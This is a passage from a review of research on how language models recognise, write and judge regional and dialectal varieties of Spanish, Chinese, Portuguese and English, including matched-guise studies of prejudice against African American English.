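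The measure of distance from Spain also has a problem, because it depends on how many words the surveys recorded. In the concepts that Moreno Fernández and Weckesser analysed, Cuba has 702 answers and Colombia 294, and they warn that the way the data were gathered may explain such differences. A short list tends to overlap less with Spain's. The five countries with the most answers (Cuba, Puerto Rico, Mexico, Nicaragua and Argentina) are also the five closest to Spain in Kawasaki's yes/no data, while Colombia is the furthest away. Closeness to Spain does not guarantee a good score, since Puerto Rico and Cuba have the lowest multiple-choice averages after Chile.

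Chile's low scores are the hardest to explain. Chile has the fourth-largest amount of text, so Kawasaki attributes its scores to its distance from Spain. But Colombia and Costa Rica are further from Spain and score nearly twice as high. The strongest and weakest models also do equally badly on Chile, though they differ greatly elsewhere. In the test by Mayor-Rocher and colleagues, GPT-4o missed only one of the ten vocabulary questions on Chile. Errors in the database's Chilean entries would produce this pattern, and Kawasaki acknowledges that annotation errors may contribute to the gaps. Moreno Fernández and Weckesser also found that Chile stands apart from all other countries, but they used the same database, so their result cannot rule out such errors. Checking a sample of the entries with people in Chile would be an easy way to find out.

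### Regional Chinese

In Spanish, the country with the most text usually comes first. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers regional vocabulary in Chinese, with 2,607 questions by native speakers from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. The questions test comprehension rather than judgments about usage. In one, a speaker recalls ordering *tī qiú* (literally "kick a ball") in a coffee shop as a child. In Singapore and Malaysia, the phrase can refer to Milo, a chocolate malt drink. The model has to pick out the replies that misunderstand the speaker, such as one that calls it naughty to play football in a coffee shop.

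On average, 11 models correctly answered 61% of the questions about Taiwan, 58% about mainland China, 54% about Malaysia, 39% about Hong Kong and 32% about Singapore. People scored between 78% and 86% in every region, so the questions about Singapore were not much harder in themselves. Models built for South-East Asia had no clear advantage there. SEA-LION, one of these, scored 37% for Singapore and 74% for Taiwan.

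Part of the 29-point gap between Taiwan and Singapore comes from the scoring. An answer counts only if the model picks exactly the right set of options, and the number of right options differs between regions. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap shrank to 19 points and Hong Kong scored lowest. Most of the Hong Kong questions are in written Cantonese, whose grammar and vocabulary differ considerably from those of standard Chinese, so they test more than knowledge of a few regional words.

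The basic prompt did not name the region, unlike the prompts in the Spanish studies. Zheng and colleagues therefore also gave five models a prompt that named the region and cast the model as an expert on it. Accuracy rose by about 4 points for Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore and by 1 point for mainland China. This suggests that many of the models had not learned the words, and that working out where a speaker came from was not their main difficulty. Qwen3, for example, misinterpreted *kopi po*, a weak coffee, as a strong black one.

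The amount of online text in a region's variety may also matter, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that. Their results do show that a low score for a smaller region can reflect a failure to understand what people there write, which is more serious than misjudging which synonym they prefer.

### Knowing a word and using it

Kawasaki's questions treat each country as one average speaker, but informants differ by age, class and region, and some of the words in VARILEX may have gone out of fashion since the surveys. The larger limit is that the questions test whether models recognize regional words, not whether they use them unprompted. A model that correctly ticks *auto* for Chile can link the word to the country when a prompt names the country and lists the options. Someone in Santiago who asks a chatbot about car insurance usually won't name the country or list words for "car". To answer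 in Chilean Spanish, the model has to infer the country from the person's writing, or know it from some other source, then produce *auto* without being given it and keep using it.

A model may also use regional words in conversation that it fails to recognize when questioned. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that people in Chile use any of the 242 predominant words it was asked about, but it might still use them when talking with a Chilean.

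## The variety models write in and what native speakers say of it

To find out which variety a model writes by default, researchers ask it neutral questions and classify the answers.

### American English by default

Nayeem and Rafiei took their 600 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of searches that people typed into Google, and ELI5, which comes from an online forum where people ask for simple explanations. They dropped any question containing a word from their list of American and British pairs, since that word could have influenced the answer. Ten models answered each question in about 50 words, once when asked for "English" and once when asked for "British English". DiAlign, the program that compares phrases with American and British books, then labelled each answer. The table gives the percentage it labelled American.

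| Model | Natural Questions, "English" | Natural Questions, "British English" | ELI5, "English" | ELI5, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 51 | 75 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 42 | 73 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69 | 46 | 68 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74 | 48 | 72 | 39 |
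| StableLM-2 1.6B | 74 | 70 | 73 | 67 |
| Velvet 2B | 73 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Falcon3 7B | 74 | 66 | 66 | 63 |

When the prompt did not specify a variety, 66% to 79% of the answers were American. DiAlign also labeled 72% to 80% of the documents in the public pretraining corpora as American, so the models write about as much American English as those corpora contain. Asking for British English lowered the share of American answers to between 30% and 51% in the seven larger models but hardly changed it in the three smallest. Even StableLM-2, the British model, gave American answers about 70% of the time when asked for British English. The small models are no more American than the others by default, so they are probably worse at following the instruction.

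The remaining 30% to 51% is harder to interpret. DiAlign has to pick one of two labels even when an answer contains nothing regional, which may well be true of 50 words about photosynthesis. Subject matter also affects the label, so an answer about the US Congress is likely to count as American whatever spelling the model uses. The change between the two requests, which was 24 to 42 percentage points in the seven larger models, is more reliable because the questions were the same. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may respond better to such requests.

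### Portuguese and Spanish

Newer models respond better in Portuguese, which has two main standards. A bus is an *ônibus* in Brazil and an *autocarro* in Portugal, and the standards also differ in grammar and in the usual words for "you". *P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) tested which standard 20 models write in. Two language experts wrote 74 conversations of two to six questions each on everyday topics, such as how to get around while a car is being repaired. The questions avoid words specific to one country but invite answers that need such words. Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers, and the table converts its scores to a scale from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European). On 200 answers, its scores agreed with those of two human experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

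| Model | No variety requested | Brazilian requested | European requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 8 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 7 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23 | 5 | 93 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 45 | 12 | 93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49 | 7 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 4 | 100 |
| Sabiá-4 (built for Brazil) | 8 | 5 | 87 |
| AMALIA 9B (built for Portugal) | 91 | 35 | 96 |

When the prompt did not request a variety, 14 of the 20 models scored below 25. Three recent models scored near the middle, which could mean that they mix the two standards, alternate between them or write sentences acceptable in both countries. The wording of the questions may also have influenced their scores. The questions were meant to be neutral, but one begins *O meu carro* (my car), and the article *o* before "my" is normal in Portugal but optional in Brazil.

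When asked for European Portuguese, Qwen3 8B scored 33 and its successor Qwen3.5 9B scored 86. Gemini 3 Flash had a near-perfect score, but this is less impressive because it graded its own answers. Models whose European Portuguese was weak at the start tended to drift towards Brazilian forms over the next two questions. The experts also found answers that combined Brazilian grammar with some vocabulary from Portugal. *ALBA* (2026), another test of European Portuguese, describes a similar difficulty in keeping Brazilian influence out of answers, even when the question is in European Portuguese.

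The results also suggest that much of a model's default variety comes from pretraining. The Gervásio models are Llama models trained further on European Portuguese. With no variety requested, the smaller Gervásio scored 12.7, and the Llama model of the same size scored 12.6. AMALIA, which was trained on European Portuguese in pretraining as well, scored 91.

For Spanish, the evidence of a default variety is indirect. BERTIN ranked words from Spain first, and Mayor-Rocher and colleagues found that models answered questions about usage best in the role of a Spaniard. Neither result shows which variety a chatbot uses when it answers an ordinary question.

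In *Performance in a dialectal profiling task of LLMs*, Freitag and Gois (2024) asked four models to write a Facebook text for a T-shirt shop in the language of each of Brazil's 27 states. Sabiá-2, a model trained for Brazilian Portuguese, wrote the same way for every state. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini varied their pronouns, verb endings and interjections, such as the well-known regional *uai* and *oxente*.

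These regional touches often gave little indication of the intended state. Three experts in dialect grammar tried to guess it, and their agreement with the right answer was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One text that Gemini set "in the heart of the Amazon" used *visse?* (you see?), which is typical of Pernambuco, far to the east. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more (0.31), so part of the difficulty may be that a short advertisement contains too little to tell neighbouring states apart.

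### Ten varieties of English in ChatGPT

The tests above used questions in neutral language. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) instead sent two ChatGPT models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, messages written in particular varieties. Both models have long been superseded, but no later study has asked speakers of so many varieties about a chatbot's replies in such detail.

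Researchers collected about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English, including personal letters from India and Kenya, text messages from Singapore, tweets in African American English and Reddit posts from British and American cities. GPT-3.5 replied to each message. For every variety, the researchers chose ten distinctive features, mostly grammatical, and two reviewers counted them in the messages and the replies. They also noted whether the spelling was American, British or consistent with both.

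| Variety | Features kept in replies (%) | American spelling, messages → replies (%) | British spelling, messages → replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78 | 47 → 52 | about 0 |
| Standard British | 72 | 4 → 33 | 45 → 5 |
| Indian | 16 | 0 → 36 | 59 → 9 |
| Nigerian | 13 | 2 → 45 | 22 → 1 |
| Kenyan | 10 | 4 → 38 | 34 → 4 |
| Irish | 4 | 1 → 27 | 58 → 2 |
| African American | 3 | 2 → 11 | 0 |
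| Scottish | 3 | 0 → 26 | 67 → 4 |
| Singaporean | 3 | 1 → 14 | 28 → 6 |
| Jamaican | 2 | 1 → 23 | 13 → 0 |

Eight of the nine British features that GPT-3.5 kept are also grammatical in SAE, and British spelling almost disappeared, so the 72% for British English does not mean that the model wrote British English. It kept features that SAE lacks much less often. For example, 19 Kenyan messages left out an article, as in "All I wish you is happy stay", but only one reply did.

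Among the eight varieties other than the two standards, GPT-3.5 kept more features of those with more potential speakers. Fleisig and colleagues take this as a sign that the amount of training text matters, which is plausible, but the trend rests on eight points and very rough population figures. The model kept mostly vocabulary, often by repeating a word from the message, such as *nyama choma*, the Kenyan name for grilled meat. Varieties whose messages contained more such words would score higher for that reason alone.

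A low score is also not a fault in itself, since an American who answers a letter from a Jamaican friend doesn't switch to Jamaican English. To find out whether the replies did any harm, Fleisig and colleagues recruited at least 11 native speakers of each variety to rate replies to messages in that variety. Each speaker rated twelve replies on five-point scales: six from GPT-3.5 with no instruction about style, three from GPT-3.5 told to match the message's style and tone, and three from GPT-4 with the same instruction.

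| Quality | GPT-3.5 without imitation, eight varieties compared with the two standards | GPT-3.5, effect of imitation | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5, both imitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | +19% | +9% | +18% |
| Demeaning content | +25% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Condescension | +15% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Comprehension of the message | −9% | −6% | +10% |
| Naturalness | −8% | no clear change | no clear change |
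| Respect | +10% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Warmth | similar | no clear change | +6% |
| Formality | varied | −14% | −20% |

The percentages are relative changes in average scores. If replies to the two standards averaged 2 out of 5 for demeaning content, a 25% increase would be half a point. Among the eight other varieties, speakers rated replies to Indian and Jamaican English the most demeaning and those to Irish English and AAE the least. But they found replies to Irish English among the most stereotyping. Only replies to AAE were not rated more stereotyping than replies to the standards.

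Native speakers thought GPT-3.5 understood their messages less well and stereotyped more when it was told to imitate their variety of English. They thought GPT-4 understood them better when imitating than GPT-3.5 did with or without imitation, but they found more stereotyping in GPT-4's imitations than in GPT-3.5's. The increase was larger for Standard American and British English (39%) than for the other varieties (14%), so the gap narrowed because replies to American and British speakers got worse. Fleisig and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so the increase is not evidence of how it normally replied.

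The gaps between varieties are less certain than the effects of imitation. Each group rated only replies to its own variety, and people in different countries may use a five-point scale differently. The messages also came from different kinds of source, and a reply to a Reddit post about a city may leave less room for stereotypes than a reply to a personal letter. The researchers found raters through Prolific, which operates mainly in Europe and North America, so many of the speakers of Nigerian or Singaporean English probably lived abroad. These problems do not apply to the effects of imitation, because the same groups judged all three kinds of reply.

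The raters' comments were mixed. A Nigerian speaker was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me", while another felt stereotyped. One AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE, and a Singaporean called the exaggerated Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) in one reply "slightly cringeworthy".

### Later studies of imitation

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral the beginning of an interview answer or a tweet by an AAE speaker, along with a few examples of AAE, and asked the models to continue it. Black Americans then rated the models' continuations and the speakers' own from −2 to 2, without knowing which were which. For the interviews, they rated the models' continuations at least as coherent as the speakers' and,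 on average, neither mocking nor offensive.

The models overdid the dialect. GPT-4o mini's interview continuations scored 1.18 for containing AAE features, while the real speakers' words scored 0.18. Llama's continuations of tweets scored 0.14 for mocking AAE, compared with −0.79 for the originals. One rater strongly agreed that a Mixtral text full of respellings such as "fo' me tuh" sounded like someone making fun of Black speakers. The good averages may also depend on the set-up. The models had examples to copy and were continuing a person's words, whereas a chatbot that replies in AAE writes as itself.

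Speakers of a dialect may not want a chatbot to reply in it, even when the dialect is accurate. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium or heavy African American English (AAE). Twelve students who regularly use AAE compared these rewrites with a Standard American English (SAE) version. The SAE version scored best on every quality, with a particularly large lead in trustworthiness and in suiting the chatbot's role, such as doctor or teacher. Heavy AAE scored worst, and it differed from the other versions in its number of respellings meant to show pronunciation.

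In speech, a different panel of eight preferred an African American voice to a standard American voice reading the same SAE text. Both panels were small groups of students from one university judging conversations between other people, so the results are weak evidence about AAE speakers in general. They do suggest that hearing a familiar voice is a different experience from reading an imitation of one's dialect.

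Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans when a model should use AAE. More of them chose SAE for formal uses such as email, and many wanted to be able to switch between the two. For text messages, they were more willing to have the model detect the user's variety and adapt to it.

In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked linguists who were native speakers to review a standard list of grammatical features in varieties of English. The linguists judged how common each feature is in their variety and whether a model should write it. Depending on the variety, they ruled out up to 90% of the listed features. For example, all of them recognised the filler "like" ("I am, like, really tired") as common, but none wanted it in a model's replies.

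Oh and colleagues then produced two versions of the same replies, one with all the dialect features that people use and one with only those the linguists had approved. Native speakers of six varieties preferred the restrained version in 81% of comparisons and the fuller one in 4%. The preference for the restrained version was strongest for Irish English, at 99%, and weakest for Indian English, at 53%. Speakers therefore object in large part to exaggerated imitation, which also fits the complaints about GPT-4 and the chatbots that used heavy AAE. A model can use regional vocabulary without exaggerating the dialect, for example by writing "press" for an Irish reader's cupboard without adding "ye" and "meself".

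### Rewriting other people's text

Models also change varieties when they edit, and can remove regional forms the writer chose. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, measured how often this happens to Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. They listed 108 expressions, such as "do the needful" (do what is necessary), and gave 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles to five small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When asked to make the texts "more professional & grammatically correct", the models removed about half of the listed expressions.

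| Kind of expression | Example | Typical replacement | Removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | Respected sir | Hello | 72 |
| Grammar | discuss about | discuss | 56 |
| Vocabulary | do the needful | take necessary action | 37 |
| All | | | 53 |

The study's headline figure is much lower, at 10%, because it is an average over texts and three prompts. The corpus contains only 624 listed expressions, so most of its 1,490 texts have none, and the average seems to count those texts as having lost nothing. The 53% figure is more informative for a writer who uses such expressions.

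Asking a model to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" modestly lowered the average loss per text, from 11.6% to 8.2%. Losses varied greatly between models, with Mistral 7B losing the most per text and Qwen3 8B the least. But Qwen3's versions were also the furthest from the originals in meaning, so it may have kept expressions for some reason other than careful editing, such as quoting the original in its answer.

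The researchers did not ask any speakers about the changes, so the study does not show that the writers would have objected. Someone who asks for a more professional email may be glad to lose "discuss about". The researchers also did not count how often the models replace similar American phrases, such as "touch base", so the changes could partly reflect a general preference for plain business prose. "Kindly" is also formal English in Britain and the United States. But the changes are consistent in direction, and a request for professional language does not require replacing "Respected sir" with "Hello".

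Two other studies found similar shifts. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used a classifier trained to tell academic authors' language backgrounds from their abstracts. After models had rewritten the abstracts, the classifier recognised as few as 11% of the British ones in one group of older texts, and labelled more abstracts from other groups as American. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) had 118 Indian and American participants write short texts, some with suggestions from a model as they typed. The suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western styles and saved the Americans more effort. This study concerns style and cultural content more than dialect, but it shows that a model's default can influence what people write.

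### Is a default a bias?

The simplest reason to call these defaults biased is the number of speakers they leave out. Oh and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers do not use SAE. The apparent default for Spanish is the variety of Spain, which has about 49 million inhabitants. Mexico has about 130 million, so a default based on the largest group would be Mexican. The Brazilian default in Portuguese does follow the largest group, since Brazil has over 210 million people and Portuguese has a little over 250 million speakers. But a reader in Lisbon still has to adapt to Brazilian words such as *ônibus* ("bus").

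People outside the default group have to correct the spelling, look up words or ask for their own variety each time, and a model may drift back after a few replies. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) are more concerned about what people come to see as correct. They expect a chatbot's default to strengthen the belief that one variety is better than others, because people tend to trust automated systems too readily. They point to American classrooms, where Black pupils have felt compelled to give up AAE for SAE, which harmed their school results and self-image. The prediction draws on this research on schools, and nobody has yet measured such an effect from chatbots.

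The main counterargument is that a model has to write in some variety, since a reply mixing *coche*, *carro* and *auto* would suit no one. A shared standard also helps people from different regions understand one another. Smith and colleagues accept this benefit but reply that it has always been unevenly spread, and that software, unlike a printed textbook, could use different varieties for different readers.

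Imitation also causes problems. Fleisig and colleagues measured stereotyping, and Smith and colleagues mention outsiders who use AAE for effect and Russian accounts that posed as Black Americans online. A model that never wrote AAE would not help with either, but AAE speakers would then lack a model that writes in their own variety, which SAE speakers take for granted. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is right, and object that a few companies make the choice without involving the communities concerned.

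Much of this disagreement depends on how much information the model has about the user. If a question gives no clue, some default is unavoidable, and critics can object only to the choice of default. GPT-3.5's use of American spelling in replies to letters written in British spelling is much harder to defend, because the letters did give a clue. Following a user's national standard is unlikely to offend, since few people would feel mocked by "colour". Speakers of a dialect such as AAE often prefer replies in the standard, at least in formal settings, provided that the model interprets the dialect correctly and can write it well on request.

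A model must also recognise the clues to a user's variety before it can follow them. Oh and colleagues asked 17 models to identify the variety used in conversations, choosing from nine options, and even the best models were right only about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in 33% of cases and mistook it for American English in 31%. If users can choose a variety in the settings, the model doesn't have to guess.

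## Matched-guise experiments: how models judge speakers

A model that recognises a speaker's dialect may also judge the speaker by it. To test this, researchers have adapted the matched-guise experiment, which psychologists devised for human listeners.

### From recordings to prompts

In 1960, Wallace Lambert and colleagues in Montreal recorded bilingual men reading the same passage in French and in English. Students rated the voices for qualities such as intelligence, dependability and good looks, without knowing that they were hearing each man twice. They rated the English recordings higher for many of these qualities, and French-speaking students did so more often than English-speaking ones. Because the men and the passage were the same, differences in the ratings reflected what the students thought of French and English speakers. Psychologists call the two recordings of one speaker *guises*.

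Linguists have since used the technique with dialects. In an experiment by King and colleagues (2022), people judged a Black speaker to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker gave an alibi in AAE than in SAE.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, replaced the listeners with language models. They inserted an AAE tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be', and recorded the probability a model gave each of a list of adjectives as the next word. They did the same with an SAE version of the tweet and compared the probabilities. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE version begins "I am so happy". No prompt mentioned race. The researchers named the method *matched guise probing*, though it does not use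 the trained classifiers also called probes.

The researchers used 2,019 AAE tweets that people had rewritten in SAE without changing the meaning. They also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. These offer less control but are closer to real life, where speakers of different dialects often write about different things. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), the newest from 2023.

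### The association score

For an adjective $x$ and $n$ pairs of tweets, the score is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p(x \mid \text{AAE tweet } i)}{p(x \mid \text{SAE tweet } i)}$$

A positive score means that the adjective is more probable after AAE. Here is a case with two pairs of tweets and invented probabilities:

| Adjective | Pair | After the AAE tweet | After the SAE tweet | Ratio | Log ratio |
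|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2 | 0.69 |
| lazy | 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| intelligent | 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| intelligent | 2 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The score is 0.24 for "lazy" and −0.46 for "intelligent", so "lazy" is typically about 1.3 times as probable after AAE as after SAE, and "intelligent" about 0.6 times as probable. Yet "intelligent" is more probable than "lazy" after every tweet, including those in AAE. The score measures only the difference between the dialects, not how common a word is in general. A high score for "lazy" therefore means that the model is more likely to call the writer lazy than if the same person had written in SAE, but not necessarily that it would do so.

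### Adjectives since 1933

In 1933 Katz and Braly gave a hundred American college students a list of adjectives and asked them to pick the five that best described each of several ethnic groups. Other psychologists repeated the survey in 1951, 1969 and 2012. Hofmann and colleagues took 37 of the 84 adjectives, those that every model's tokenizer keeps as a single token, and ranked them by their association with African American English (AAE). For comparison, they used prompts that named a race, such as "A person who is Black tends to be" and the same prompt with "white".

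| Source | Five strongest adjectives, in order |
|---|---|
| People, 1933, about African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 1969 | musical, lazy, sensitive, ignorant, religious |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, AAE text | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5, AAE text | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4, AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
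| GPT-3.5, race named | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

The researchers measured how highly each model ranked the adjectives that people had chosen, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and a random ranking gets about 0.16. The four models they could score reached 0.32 to 0.47 for the 1933 survey but only 0.19 to 0.23 for the 2012 survey, and the 2012 scores are not reliably better than chance. So the models' associations with AAE resemble the prejudices of the 1930s more than those of recent years. When the prompt named the race, the order reversed, and the models agreed most with the 2012 survey.

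The contrast between the two kinds of prompt is especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models tested that had post-training with human feedback. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, GPT-3.5's top five adjectives average −1.03 for AAE text and 1.05 when the prompt names Black people. Both averages use the same model, adjectives and formula, so they can be compared directly.

Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the models' stereotypes about AAE speakers are more negative than any researchers have ever recorded in people. This claim is weaker because it compares different things. Survey respondents were asked about a named group, and many would be careful about what they said, while the models' scores come from text in a dialect and are relative to SAE. A fair comparison would give people the same tweets and adjectives. The harsh reactions to the alibi in AAE suggest that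 people might not do much better than the models.

### Jobs and verdicts

The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4.5% less probable after AAE text than after SAE text. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest associations with AAE. Cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian were among the strongest.

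They compared these scores with a US survey in which people rated the prestige of occupations from 1 to 9. Occupations with an association with AAE one standard deviation higher were rated about 0.4 points lower on average, and the association accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a preprint by the same team, reports the results for each model. The link is clear in GPT-2 and weaker in RoBERTa and T5. It is not statistically significant in GPT-3.5, probably because its associations with AAE were mostly music and entertainment. The team could not run this test on GPT-4, so the evidence about job prestige comes almost entirely from models without post-training.

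The experiments on crime used tweets that had nothing to do with any crime. In one, the prompt said that someone was accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement, and left the model to continue with "acquitted" or "convicted". In another, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between a life sentence and a death sentence. A third test asked whether the person's IQ was high or low.

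| Model | Convicted, AAE / SAE (%) | Sentenced to death, AAE / SAE (%) | Low IQ, AAE / SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 / 63.6 | 39.4 / 29.2 | 58.7 / 53.7 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 / 60.9 | 33.4 / 30.0 | 72.1 / 60.4 |
| T5 | not tested | 13.1 / 13.0 | 72.8 / 67.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 / 34.5 | 41.0 / 30.2 | 36.7 / 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 / 35.3 | 10.5 / 6.2 | 94.5 / 83.0 |
| All | 68.7 / 62.1 | 27.7 / 22.8 | 67.0 / 60.3 |

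AAE speakers fared worse in every comparison, though T5's death sentence rates for the two dialects were practically equal. In some individual model versions, SAE speakers fared worse. The smaller RoBERTa, for example, chose the death sentence for 24.6% of AAE statements and 28.8% of SAE ones.

The researchers divided each outcome's probability after the statement by its probability without any statement, and counted whichever outcome came out higher, so the percentages do not show how often a model would answer "convicted" or "death". Suppose a model gives "life" 0.90 and "death" 0.10 when the defendant has said nothing, and 0.88 and 0.12 after a tweet. The adjusted values are 0.98 for life and 1.2 for death, so this counts as a death sentence, although life is still about seven times as likely. The procedure is sensible for detecting small shifts, but it is also why GPT-4 can seem to assign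 a low IQ to 83% of SAE speakers, and why only the differences between the dialects are informative.

Some of those differences also depend on whether the AAE and SAE tweets have the same meaning. The gap in death sentences was 3 percentage points when the meanings matched and 8.5 when the tweets were unrelated. The gap in convictions was 8.5 points for matched tweets and 2.7 for unrelated ones.

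### Is it really the dialect?

Tweets differ in more than grammar, so Hofmann and colleagues also tested single features of AAE in very short phrases. They measured stereotype strength as the average association of the adjectives from the 1933 survey minus the average for all other adjectives. The table shows averages over GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

| Feature | AAE | SAE | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|---|
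| "be" for habits | she be drinking | she's usually drinking | 0.111 |
| "finna" | she finna help | she's gonna help | 0.070 |
| "been" without "has" | she been pulling | she's been pulling | 0.062 |
| missing "is" | she parking | she's parking | 0.058 |
| "ain't" | she ain't walking | she isn't walking | 0.054 |
| "-in" for "-ing" | chattin | chatting | 0.049 |
| "stay" for frequent habits | she stay writing | she's usually writing | 0.044 |
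| missing "-s" | she sing | she sings | 0.013 |

A strength of 0.111 means that "she be drinking" made the old stereotypical adjectives about 12% more probable relative to the others. All eight averages are reliably above zero, although not every feature had a clear effect in every model. These phrases contain no topic and, except for "chattin", no respelling that could be mistaken for a typing error, so they are the best evidence that the grammar itself triggers the associations. In another test, a program inserted AAE features into ordinary sentences. The strength was 0.069 for sentences with at least three features and 0.029 for those with one.

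The team also considered whether the models might be prejudiced against every dialect. Using several versions of short stories, they measured how strongly the models associated each dialect with stereotypes about African Americans. The strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, and the last figure is not distinguishable from zero. Similarly, "finna" had twice the effect of "fixin to", its equivalent in the American South. A general prejudice against dialects is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But because the test used only stereotypes about African Americans, a model could hold different prejudices against Indian speakers and still score zero. RoBERTa also reacted to Indian English (0.046) almost as strongly as to AAE (0.053).

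The researchers also tested whether the models react to anything that looks like bad writing, by randomly changing, dropping or inserting words and letters in the SAE tweets. The corrupted tweets were much harder for the models to predict than the AAE ones, with an average perplexity in GPT-2 of 882 compared with 339. But their stereotype strength was about half as high, at 0.048 compared with 0.097. An invented error, "he am going", had no effect.

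This shows that the prejudice does not simply grow with how strange a text looks. Careless-looking writing may still contribute, since random errors alone produced half the effect. Some of the AAE tweets also contain slips and casual spellings that the SAE versions correct, such as "cus" for "because".

The pairs have other flaws. In one, the translator turned "I'm finna go to sleep" into "I am finally going to sleep", although "finna" means "about to". In another, a racial slur that the writer uses casually became "guy". A model that calls the original ruder may be reacting to the slur rather than the grammar. The researchers' short phrases avoid these problems, but they also produced small effects, and the team did not test them on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

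### Newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers and companies often use such models to label texts in bulk, for example as toxic or harmless. Törnberg wrote 15 personal introductions and 20 short messages in SAE, made an AAE version of each by adding features from a published list, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about both versions. The gap in the table is the percentage of "yes" answers for AAE minus the percentage for SAE, averaged over the models.

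| Question | Gap (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

These gaps are far larger than those in the older experiments, partly because a small change in probability can flip a yes-or-no answer. They also show that prejudice against AAE appears in current models' answers, not only in the underlying probabilities.

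The six questions don't measure prejudice equally well. Törnberg says that nothing in the language justifies a lower rating for professional tone, but "professional" commonly means following office conventions, which exclude AAE whether or not they should. A model that answers "no" may be applying that meaning accurately. The gaps for intelligence and hireability are smaller but still large, and they are harder to excuse. The experiment also used only 15 introductions, and asking each model every question fifty times doesn't make up for that.

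Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann's team. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, made up of six pairs of opposites such as politeness and rudeness. The models rated each tweet on its own in one set-up and both versions of a tweet together in the other, as a recruiter might compare two applicants. The table shows average ratings for half of the traits in the side-by-side set-up.

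| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE / AAE | GPT-4o mini, SAE / AAE | DeepSeek-V3, SAE / AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Politeness | 3.75 / 3.15 | 3.26 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.26 |
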